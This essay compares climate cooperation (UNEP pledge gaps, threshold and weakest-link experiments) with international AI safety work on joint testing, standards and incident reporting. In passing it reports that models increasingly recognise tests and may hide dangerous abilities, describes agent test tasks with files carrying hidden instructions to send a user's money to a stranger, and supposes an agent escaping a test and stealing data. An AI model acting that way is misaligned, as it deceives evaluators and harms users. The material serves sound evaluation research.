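Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' climate pledges with the agreed goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the main projections from UNEP's October 2026 report. Present policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Warming would reach 2.6°C if governments carried out their pledges in full and then kept up a similar effort, and about 2.1°C if they also met their long-term net-zero emissions targets.

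Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent analysis, gives almost the same figures. The table also includes the two previous years' projections from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025).

| Projection for 2100 | Present policies | Pledges carried out | Long-term targets met too |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C | – |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | – |
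| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |

If every government met its pledge, warming in 2100 would be only 0.2°C lower than under present policies. Most of the gap between present policies and the goal would remain, so the main weakness is that governments promise too little. The gap between pledges and policies was wider a year earlier. As the Mail & Guardian explains, it narrowed because UNEP replaced the American pledge with present American policies in its calculation, not because governments had become better at delivering.

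The shortfall is larger when measured in emissions. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent from their 2025 level by 2035. The least harmful path that UNEP still considers possible requires a cut of 45 per cent, and warming would still peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C before falling.

The secretariat of the Framework Convention uses a different method and base year for its own estimate. It found that the new pledges would bring emissions 6 per cent below the 2019 level by 2035, according to The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The cut would be 9 per cent if countries also met their conditional targets, which usually depend on outside help. Keeping warming below 2°C would take a cut of 37 per cent.

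The secretariat is more hopeful about the long-term targets. If governments met those as well, its best estimates of warming would range from 1.7°C to 2.3°C, according to The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026). But most of these targets are due around 2050, so future governments will have to meet them.

Parties have been much better at submitting pledges than at strengthening them. Between January 2024 and August 2026, 154 parties submitted 127 new pledges, covering about 70 per cent of global emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). There are fewer pledges than parties because the European Union and its 27 members file one together. 137 parties have also submitted progress reports in the common format. But the International Energy Agency concluded in *The new round of NDCs does not imply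 stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) that the new pledges would not cut emissions any faster each year than the previous ones, although each round is expected to go further under the Paris Agreement.

The United States began to withdraw from the Paris Agreement in January 2025 and left a year later, for the second time. KJZZ's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is trying to leave all of the UN's climate work, which it says burdens Americans unfairly, and planned to skip the November 2026 talks in Turkey. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026), this was 70 per cent of the combined increase in all the countries whose emissions grew. UNEP attributes the worse outlook under the 2026 pledges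 to the American withdrawal and to revised figures for past emissions.

UNEP calculated in 2025 that other countries would have to cut an extra 2 billion tonnes a year to make up for the American withdrawal, as The Independent's *UN report* notes. So far they have not done so. Climate Action Tracker finds that global progress has stalled for five years, with reverses in some countries cancelling out advances in others.

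### How much of the improvement is due to Paris?

Projected warming has still fallen a long way, by roughly a degree. Before the agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C, according to The Independent, although some estimates from the time were closer to 3.5°C. Present policies lead to 2.8°C. Emissions growth has also slowed, from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016, Carbon Brief reports.

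Not all of this can be attributed to the agreement. Measuring its effect requires knowing what would have happened without it, but almost every country joined at about the same time, leaving no group of non-members for comparison. Several other things changed after 2015. Solar capacity grew seven times faster than forecasters had expected, and renewable electricity as a whole three times faster, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). This was partly because solar panels became very cheap, and Germany and China had been subsidising them since long before the Paris conference.

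Projections made before and after the change in American policy also suggest that technology matters a great deal. Semafor's *Trump's long-term impact on global warming limited, reports suggest* (2025) describes two studies that put warming under present policies at 2.8°C despite the American reversals. The research group Rhodium, which produced one of the studies, had given the same figure under the Biden administration. Cheaper renewables and other countries' policies had offset the change in American policy. These findings are compatible with the agreement being useful, since it may be one reason the other countries kept their policies.

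Projections of what the pledges will achieve change partly because the calculations change. UNEP's warming projection for fully delivered pledges fell by about 0.3°C in 2025, but a third of that came from updated methods. In November 2025, the secretariat expected the pledges to cut emissions by about 12 per cent by 2035, according to allAfrica's *Global Emissions Could Fall 12 Percent By 2035 Under Current Climate Pledges* (2025). Less than a year later, after the United States had left and more countries had submitted actual pledges, the secretariat's estimate had fallen to 6 per cent.

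There is good evidence that climate policies work. Scripps News reports that UNEP reviewed more than 220 of them for its 2026 edition and found that many had cut emissions. The agreement may have encouraged governments to adopt such policies and persuaded investors that demand for clean energy would last. It probably contributed to the cuts, but nobody can say how much. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers can change one rule, keep everything else the same and see what people do.

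### A known target and a probable loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with 180 students in 30 groups of six. Each student received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. After each round, everyone saw what the others had given. A group had to collect €120, or €20 per member if they shared the cost equally. If it succeeded, the members kept whatever they had left. If it failed, they lost that money with a probability known from the start. Nobody got back the money in the common account, which paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate.

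Ten groups played at each of three probabilities of loss. A student who gave an equal share in a group that succeeded would keep €20, while one who gave nothing in a group that failed would keep, on average, €40 times the chance of escaping the loss.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Average kept after giving nothing, if the group fails | Kept after an equal share, if the group succeeds | Groups that succeeded |
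|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the chance of loss was 10 per cent, paying for safety was not worthwhile, and no group reached the target. When it was 90 per cent, paying was clearly worthwhile, yet half the groups still failed. Those groups had collected €113 on average, which was nearly enough to be safe, and their members usually lost the money they had left. Some students had given less than an equal share early on, and the others were unwilling or unable to make up the whole difference in the last rounds.

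The students in this experiment could not make promises. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues used a similar game in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (2011), but let some groups announce what they intended to give. More of those groups reached the target than groups that could not make announcements. Voluntary pledges can therefore help when people know how much they need in total, because each person can judge from the pledges whether the others are likely to do their part.

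### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people do not know how much they need to contribute in total. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had ten cheap chips worth 10 cents each, ten expensive chips worth €1 each, and a separate fund of €20. Each chip contributed paid every group member 5 cents. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15 from the fund. The students first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, then decided what to contribute.

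In some groups, the students knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. If each gives 15, using the cheap ones first, the group is safe. A student who then holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but costs everyone, including himself, €15, so nobody has a reason to give less. There is also a bad outcome in which nobody gives anything. If the others give nothing, a student has no reason to give either, because he cannot supply 150 chips alone. The students need to make sure that they all expect the good outcome. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, and pledges are well suited to solving it.

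In other groups, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Each chip above 100 then lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the student who gives it, or 20 cents with the 5-cent payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten, so students again have a reason to free ride. A selfish student gives nothing, even though the group would do best if its members gave all 200 chips.

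The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, even when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, since holding back a chip still cost each member €15 on average. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and groups were almost sure to give too little. Barrett and Dannenberg think this may explain why governments agree on a limit to warming and then act as if the danger did not exist.

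Better science would help only if it narrowed the range of possible thresholds far enough. With the payments in this game, if the range covered only ten chips, each chip within it would lower the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points and be worth €1.55 to the student who gave it, more than it cost. If the range covered 20 chips, each would be worth 80 cents to the giver, less than it cost, so students would again gain by free riding. The switch comes at a range of about 16 chips. In a later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar divide in behaviour. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow, but almost never when it was wide.

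### Does review make people give more?

The Paris Agreement relies on review to put pressure on governments that do too little. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea in *An experimental investigation into "pledge and review" in climate negotiations* (2016). Players chose a target for their group, made individual pledges and then contributed. In some groups they could also review one another's conduct, but a bad review carried no financial penalty. Review led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but it had little effect on how much they contributed.

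A likely reason is that players can raise a pledge without paying anything at the time, so a player who expects criticism can put it off by promising more. Governments' pledges under the Paris Agreement are modest and not very far from present policies. If governments behaved like these players, they would have made generous pledges and kept none of them. Many governments seem to promise roughly what they already expect to do, perhaps because a broken promise can embarrass them in front of voters or lose them a case in their own courts.

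Students who play for an hour do not face those pressures, so the experiment may understate how much review can influence states. Review also gives governments information they would need for any stronger measure, such as a trade penalty. But neither the experiment nor the Paris record gives much reason to think that review alone will make a country do something expensive it would otherwise avoid.

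### When the lowest effort decides

In all these games, a generous player could make up for a mean one. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a weakest-link game, where this is impossible. They had seven groups of 14 to 16 students. In each of ten rounds, every student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student's payment for the round, in dollars, was

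0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (the student's own effort).

If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30, the most anyone could earn. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Nobody had a reason to free ride, because a student who dropped from 7 to 6 while the others stayed at 7 would earn 10 cents less. But a student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

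In the first round, about a third of the students chose 7 and hardly any chose 1. Within a few rounds, the lowest effort in every group had fallen to 1, and by the tenth round about seven in ten students chose 1. They failed because each doubted that all the others would choose a high number, even though their interests did not conflict.

This doubt matters much more in larger groups. Suppose a student thinks that each other player has a 95 per cent chance of choosing 7 and will otherwise choose 1. With one partner, choosing 7 earns $1.24 on average, far more than the safe 70 cents from choosing 1. With 15 others, the chance that all of them choose 7 is only 46 per cent, so choosing 7 earns 66 cents on average, less than the safe choice. When Van Huyck and colleagues had students play in fixed pairs, most pairs settled on 7.

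Large groups can sometimes coordinate on high effort if they start small and grow gradually. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, began with pairs and slowly added players who had seen the earlier results. Some of these groups kept their effort high even at 12 members, which groups that start large rarely do.

### What carries over to frontier AI

If frontier developers were equally capable and the least careful one determined the outcome, they would be playing something like the lowest-effort game. The experiments offer some hope in that case, because there are few enough developers for trust to be possible. Weber's result suggests that two governments or companies could start with an agreement between themselves and admit others once it had a good record.

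But the lowest-effort game leaves out the prize for winning a race. A student who chose a low effort earned less than if everyone had chosen 7, whereas a developer that skips precautions may get ahead of its rivals. If the experimenters had paid a bonus of more than 10 cents to whoever chose the lowest number, a student would have gained by dropping from 7 to 6 while the others stayed at 7. Trust would then not have been enough, because even a student who was certain that the others would choose 7 would have had a reason to undercut them.

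The threshold games fit frontier AI less well because their payments were interchangeable. A group that needed €120 could get it from any of its members, but one developer's precautions cannot replace another's.

In most of these experiments, the players were also equal. Tavoni and colleagues gave some players more money than others, and fewer groups reached the target, although pledges offset much of the drop. But these players differed only in wealth, and a euro from a poor player did as much good as a euro from a rich one. Frontier developers also differ in how much danger they create and in what they stand to gain by going faster. A pledge from the leading developer and one from a distant follower may be worth very different amounts, and no experiment described here tests this.

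The result about unknown thresholds is the most worrying for AI, since nobody knows how capable a system must be before losing control of it becomes likely. Suppose a developer can improve its system in small steps, and one of the next 100 steps, each equally likely, will cause a catastrophe. The developer gains 2 from every step, but in a catastrophe it would lose 100 and the world would lose 1,000. If the developer knew that the 60th step would cause the catastrophe, it would stop at the 59th without any treaty. If it does not know, the first step carries a 1 per cent risk, an expected loss of 1, so it goes ahead. The risk of each further step rises as the safe ones run out, but the developer still gains on average by continuing until 50 steps remain. By then, there is a 50 per cent chance that the catastrophe has happened. Even the first step is bad for the world, with an expected loss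 of 10 for a gain of 2.

The AI case is worse than the experiment in one respect, because a single developer can cause a disaster even if all the others hold back. In the experiment, the group's total contributions decided whether disaster struck, so one selfish student did limited harm.

Governments could agree on a limit of their own, such as a score on a test of dangerous abilities that no system may exceed without further safeguards. This should make pledges easier to compare and breaches easier to see. But in the experiment, students who knew the threshold met it because they were sure to lose €15 if they fell short. A developer that slightly exceeds an agreed limit, by contrast, will probably suffer no catastrophe and may expect to gain a great deal. To enforce the limit, governments would have to impose a penalty, such as a fine or a sales ban, that cost the developer more than it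 gained by exceeding the limit. That would work only for developers within their reach, and each government would need to believe that the others would punish their own companies too.

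## Which parts of AI safety grow with every contribution?

Only a few governments could penalise a frontier developer for exceeding an agreed limit. Other countries can still improve AI safety, for example by translating safety tests, reviewing scientific evidence or fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. Only some of this work adds up in much the same way as emissions cuts.

To tell which parts of AI safety grow with every contribution, it helps to ask whether one more ordinary contributor, meaning a country or organisation without a frontier system, would raise the total, and whether its work could replace work that someone else would otherwise have to do. The answer to both is yes for a tonne of emissions avoided, but no for precautions inside a frontier laboratory, because a university in Lima cannot secure a company's computers in California.

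Many safety tasks fall in between because they produce knowledge, and contributions to knowledge add up only to the extent that they differ. If two countries each avoid a tonne of emissions, the atmosphere contains two tonnes less, but if both translate the same test questions into Swahili, the second translation only adds a little confidence in the first.

### Sorting the tasks

Blomquist and colleagues sort safety tasks by the same three rules economists apply to other public goods. They put the joint development of standards for assessing AI systems under aggregate effort, another name for summation. They put basic safety capabilities and monitoring under the weakest-link rule, because unsafe development in one country could endanger all the others, as an outbreak of disease can. Breakthroughs fall under the best-shot rule. One of their examples is formal verification, or proving mathematically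 that a program does what its designers specified.

A single task often has stages that depend on contributions in different ways, so this sorting needs refining. Blomquist and colleagues compare work on assessment standards to the phasing out of ozone-depleting gases, which required both the countries that made the gases and those that used them to take part. Writing a standard requires far fewer participants, so the comparison better fits the next stage, when developers have to adopt it.

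Breakthroughs also have two stages, the search for a method and its use. Once somebody has found a good method of verification, everyone can use it, and an inferior method adds nothing. But nobody knows beforehand who will find it. If ten research teams each have an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 per cent, and an eleventh team raises it to 43 per cent. Ordinary contributors can therefore help with the search, even though the world needs only one success.

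The weakest-link rule applies to a country only if somebody there could do the dangerous thing. Few countries could host a frontier project, so monitoring data centres in every country would add little to frontier safety. Monitoring the misuse of open-weight models is useful in far more countries.

Blomquist and colleagues also warn against negotiating international agreements on measures that individual organisations could carry out effectively alone. So even where every contribution adds to safety, a treaty is justified only if there is some reason why countries would do too little without one.

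### How the value of testing accumulates

Evaluation science studies how to measure what AI systems can do and how safely they behave. A test needs tasks and a scoring method. Once one institute has published these, others can try them on new systems, translate them, add tasks or repeat the test to check the result.

In late 2024, for example, a Singaporean government agency and the organisation Humane Intelligence ran a challenge in which participants from across the Asia-Pacific tried to provoke harmful answers from AI models in several languages. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the partners developed a method other countries can readily use, and the results gave them data for new tests.

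Suppose an AI system has a dangerous flaw, and each independent test has a 0.2 probability of finding it. One test misses the flaw with probability 0.8, so n tests all miss it with probability 0.8ⁿ. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67 per cent for five tests and 89 per cent for ten.

Each additional test adds less than the one before. The first raises the chance of finding the flaw by 20 percentage points, the sixth by 6.6 and the eleventh by 2.1. By contrast, avoiding a tonne of emissions does about as much good whether it is the first tonne avoided that year or the last.

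Even so, testing creates a free-riding problem that burden-sharing can solve. Suppose finding the flaw is worth $100 million to the world and each test costs $5 million. The first test is worth $20 million, the seventh $5.2 million and the eighth $4.2 million, so the world should pay for seven. But a country that receives a tenth of the benefit gains only $2 million from the first test, so it won't pay for a test alone. If ten such countries split the cost of seven tests, each pays $3.5 million for an expected benefit of $7.9 million.

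This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which real tests rarely are. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that none of the tests can find the flaw, and that otherwise each test has a 40 per cent chance of finding it. A single test still has a 20 per cent chance of success, but adding more tests now helps much less.

| Number of tests | Chance of finding the flaw, independent tests | Chance of finding the flaw, shared blind spot |
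|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. If a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, ten institutes running similar tests may all miss the same flaw. An eleventh institute would then contribute more by inventing a different kind of test than by repeating the usual one.

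### Three joint tests

Several governments have already tried to pool this work. In 2024 they set up a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has published three joint tests, beginning with a pilot in November 2024 led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes.

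The second joint test examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. All the members except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes started with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They translated these into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and people fluent in each language checked its verdicts.

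Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. Finding such cases required people who could read the answers, so each language added something new, and Kenya's work on Swahili could not have replaced Canada's on Farsi.

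Replication was also useful. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese with slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the differences affected the results. Singapore also ran the English prompts three times and the Japanese ones twice, and considered the results consistent enough to use a single run for the main analysis.

The same nine members carried out the third test, on AI agents, in 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. In the first, led by Singapore, two agents each faced 156 tasks involving fraud or sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the malicious request or handled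 the harmless one safely.

The better agent passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14 to 35 per cent. Models in the earlier, conversational test did much better, though the tasks and models were different. Automated judges disagreed with human judges in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, and were usually too lenient. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, so speakers of these languages were especially useful as checkers.

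Pooling also makes measurements more precise. If an agent passes 46 per cent of 156 tasks, the usual margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With nine times as many different tasks, it would be less than 3 points. But the nine task sets in this exercise were translations of one another, so combining them improved precision by less than that.

The second strand, led by the United Kingdom, tested two other agents on hacking challenges and found faults in the tests themselves. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In one group of challenges, possible problems with the test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The scores might therefore have understated what the agents could do. When one institute finds such a fault and publishes a correction,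 every later user of the test benefits.

Seah and colleagues stress that the exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and that the scores mattered less. The exercises are therefore good evidence that institutes can build better tests together, but weak evidence about the safety of frontier systems, since they covered only a few models, all already released.

### Who can run the tests?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) traces each member's part in the three joint tests and finds no published exercise since. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Several others ran some tests of their own, but no document shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. For the third test, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, which Singapore ran and scored by its own methods. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.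 Canada is rich, so lack of money probably isn't the whole explanation.

Adan and colleagues call this a control gap. An institute that writes tasks but cannot run them depends on someone else to repeat the test when a new model comes out. They also examined twelve African evaluation projects, and all relied on temporary support such as research grants or free computing credits. None had documented access to a company's unreleased models, so their results came too late to influence the decision to release. Twelve projects are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that contributions may stop accumulating when a grant ends.

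Computing power is not always the obstacle. A study led from Barcelona used a single consumer-grade graphics chip to test AI on ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The African partners collected the images but did not design the test or analyse the results. Adan and colleagues think the partners lacked the necessary combination of expertise, institutional support and authority.

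The main obstacle to testing frontier systems is access, which depends on developers' agreement in both the United States and Britain. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI, the American testing centre, has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that it can see what the underlying model can do. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes similar agreements with Britain's AISI.

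A government can also cut off access to models. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving AISI early access to their models until 11 October 2026. Suppose ten institutes could each independently find a flaw with probability 0.2, but only three may examine the system before release. The chance that at least one finds the flaw is 49 per cent, compared with 89 per cent if all ten had access. However skilled the other seven are, they cannot raise that figure directly, though they can give the three better tests.

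Sharing a test can also reduce its value. Once the questions circulate widely, developers may train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores become a poor measure of how the models handle unfamiliar problems. For this reason, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports, CAISI (by then renamed CAISSI) and the company Scale AI recently kept the data from a new test out of circulation. The test has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Canada's institute recommends openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold dangerous material. Institutes can therefore share methods more freely than questions, and they need new questions regularly.

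### Writing a standard and using it

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a model or keeping an agent isolated during a test. Drafting one pools effort well because each new participant may notice an ambiguity or a missing case. But the returns diminish, and a very large group may take longer to agree. In 2023 the American standards agency, NIST, formed a consortium of more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* explains that one of the consortium's groups now writes "zero drafts", early texts for private standards bodies to develop further.

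The international network completed its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers the automated evaluation of language models. One of its aims, according to AISI, is to make evaluations comparable. Suppose one institute reports that a model solves 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and another reports 30 per cent for a different model. If the second institute allowed ten attempts at each task and the first only one, readers can't tell from the scores which model is more dangerous.

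Adopting a method works differently from drafting one, because the value of a shared method depends on how many others use it. Two institutes that use the same method can compare one pair of results. Ten institutes can compare 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Each newcomer therefore adds more than the last, unlike repeated tests of the same system, which add less each time. Once a method is common, institutes have a good reason to adopt it without a treaty, but few may want to go first.

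The effectiveness of a standard meant to prevent a catastrophe depends much more on who adopts it. In the invented example with 23 developers, the total risk was 20.4 per cent. Suppose a safety standard halves the risk at every developer that follows it. The total falls by 0.8 percentage points if only the twenty small developers adopt it, and by 8.9 if only the three riskiest do. A standard that frontier developers ignore therefore does little to reduce frontier risk, even if nearly everyone else follows it.

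After the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called in October 2026 for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. A few days earlier, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Both rely on binding rules for developers, but they disagree about who should impose them.

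Countries without frontier developers can still influence adoption as customers. If enough large buyers insist on a standard, a developer may find it cheaper to comply everywhere than to maintain separate products. Governments can also recognise one another's standards, so a company doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. The United Kingdom and Canada agreed in October 2026 to work on interoperable AI security standards for this purpose, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Neither step helps much against a system that a developer uses only internally.

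### Pooling evidence and reports of accidents

A scientific assessment gathers what researchers already know and judges how reliable it is, as the IPCC does for climate change. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) does this for AI. More than 100 experts contributed, and a team of over 30 wrote the text. Companies, civil society groups, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft. The report lists China, India, Kenya and Rwanda among the nominating countries, but not the United States.

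An ordinary country can contribute evidence and criticism to such a report. Researchers in Nairobi may know how people there use AI and which failures they encounter, while colleagues elsewhere may notice errors in the analysis. Wide participation may also make governments more willing to accept the findings, since officials can ask an expert they nominated about them. As with testing, though, the hundredth reviewer will probably find fewer new errors than the tenth.

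Overlap between assessments can waste effort, so the report's 2026 edition focuses more narrowly on risks that emerge at the frontier, partly to complement the United Nations' scientific panel, which covers a broader range of concerns. Because the report makes no policy recommendations, its effect on safety depends on what governments and companies do with it.

It also goes out of date quickly. The February edition stated that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. If the length of such tasks doubles every four months, the true figure will be eight times higher a year later. Developers also know things about their unreleased systems that outside scientists do not, and adding more outside scientists does not give them that knowledge.

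Incident reports add up more easily. Accidents can happen wherever people use AI, and victims can report them without the developer's permission. Suppose a fault in a popular system causes one accident a year in each of 20 countries, and investigators recognise the pattern once they have seen five cases. A country working alone would need about five years to recognise it, but all 20 would need only about three months if they pooled their reports. Any five reports are enough, so a report from one country can replace a report from another.

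Pooling reports works only if investigators can tell that they describe the same kind of event. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to nuclear safety, where the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents. In public health, the International Health Regulations require countries to report certain events within a fixed time. AI incidents are harder to classify. If an agent escapes from a test, steals data and then helps a criminal, the incident could belong in several categories.

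The 400 scientists also want a registry of significant security incidents and think it should eventually be public. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who did not sign their letter, argues that recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to humanity's existence. A registry would be useful even if he is right, because engineers can learn from one another's failures. The bigger difficulty is that companies have reasons to keep incidents quiet. A victim outside the company can report the damage, but often only the developer has the records that explain it.

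### Which kinds of resilience add up?

Societal resilience is a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm once a dangerous AI capability exists. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues for more attention to it because controlling a capability becomes harder as more developers acquire it. The paper distinguishes between avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For hacking, a government might prosecute attackers to deter others, help hospitals secure their computers, and make sure they keep backups.

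The nearest equivalent in climate policy is adaptation, such as building a sea wall. A wall in Rotterdam does not protect Dhaka. Since the benefit stays local, a country has good reason to pay for its own wall if it can afford one, and free riding is much less of a problem than it is with emissions cuts. Some measures against AI risks resemble sea walls, while others protect people abroad or work only if nearly everyone takes part.

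**Software patching** combines several rules. Many people can search for flaws in a program, and each additional searcher raises the chance of finding one before an attacker does. The supplier then needs to write only one good patch for all its users, but every user has to install it. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals in England and organisations in many other countries, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited.

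Installing a patch mainly protects the organisation that does it, unless an attacker can move from one organisation to another. Suppose 50 offices share a network and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of having missed a patch. An attacker then has a 64 per cent chance of being able to get in. If one office installs every patch, that figure falls by less than one percentage point. If all 50 halve their chance of missing one, it falls to 39 per cent. Rich organisations may therefore gain by helping poorer ones on the same network.

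**Screening of DNA orders** is closer to a pure weakest-link task. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous virus or bacterium, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. If 49 out of 50 companies do this, an attacker who knows which one does not can order from it, so the other 49 provide little protection.

An attacker who doesn't know which companies screen and picks one at random will face screening 98 per cent of the time. Against such attackers, each company that starts screening adds another 2 percentage points of protection, as in a sum. AI could weaken this protection by helping attackers find the company that doesn't screen. Getting the last few companies to screen, wherever they are, would then be more valuable than improving the checks at the others.

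**Protection of infrastructure** has mostly local benefits. If a city secures its waterworks against hackers, its own residents benefit, and other cities gain only the lessons it shares. Linked systems are an exception. In September 2003, a tree caused a fault on a power line in Switzerland, and the failures that followed left almost all of Italy without electricity. A blackout caused by an AI-assisted attack on one country's grid could spread in the same way, so neighbouring countries have reason to help protect that grid.

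**Crisis response** depends on whether different organisations' plans fit together. Suppose a dangerous agent is running on rented computers. The cloud company plans to wait for an order from the regulator, the regulator plans to wait for a report from the developer, and the developer plans to wait for the cloud company's records. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, but nobody would act. A fourth organisation with an excellent plan would help only if it could break the deadlock.

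Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect this kind of coordination. One reason is that preparation benefits society widely, but the burden falls on the few organisations that must slow down, limit a product or keep staff on standby, so they prepare too little. Companies may also avoid committing to a response in advance because they want to keep their options open.

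To remedy this, he proposes a registry of plans for possible crises. A public authority would publish scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts in these plans. To discourage empty promises, an organisation might have to put up a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act.

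The bond may matter more than the plans, because in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment on pledge and review, players who faced criticism promised more but contributed little more. Nobody has yet tested whether a registry would do better. But unlike a pledge to reduce risk, a registry lets organisations compare their planned responses without first agreeing on how likely a disaster is.

Resilience is most useful against harm that society can survive, such as a wave of hacking. It would help much less if people permanently lost control of a very capable AI system. Mengesha himself thinks prevention should still come first for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future.

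Because many components have stages that follow different rules, the table lists some of those stages separately.

| Component | Combining rule | Useful contributors | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods and datasets | Sum of distinct contributions | Institutes and language speakers in any country | Overlap and leaked questions |
| Tests of unreleased frontier systems | Chance of finding a flaw rises, with diminishing returns | Institutes with access | Consent of developers and their governments |
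| Drafting standards | Sum, with diminishing returns | Experts in any country | Slow agreement in large groups |
| Adopting safety standards | Weighted sum, with most weight on the riskiest developers | Frontier developers, and governments or buyers that can press them | Developers that ignore the standard |
| Scientific assessment | Sum of distinct evidence and criticism | Researchers in any country | Information that companies keep private |
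| Incident reporting | Sum of comparable reports | Victims, users and developers | Unreported incidents |
| Writing software patches | Best-shot | The supplier, with help from anyone who finds flaws | Speed of attackers |
| Installing software patches | Mostly local, but weakest-link on shared networks | Every user | Users without staff or money |
| Screening DNA orders | Weakest-link against informed attackers | Every company that makes DNA | Companies that don't screen |
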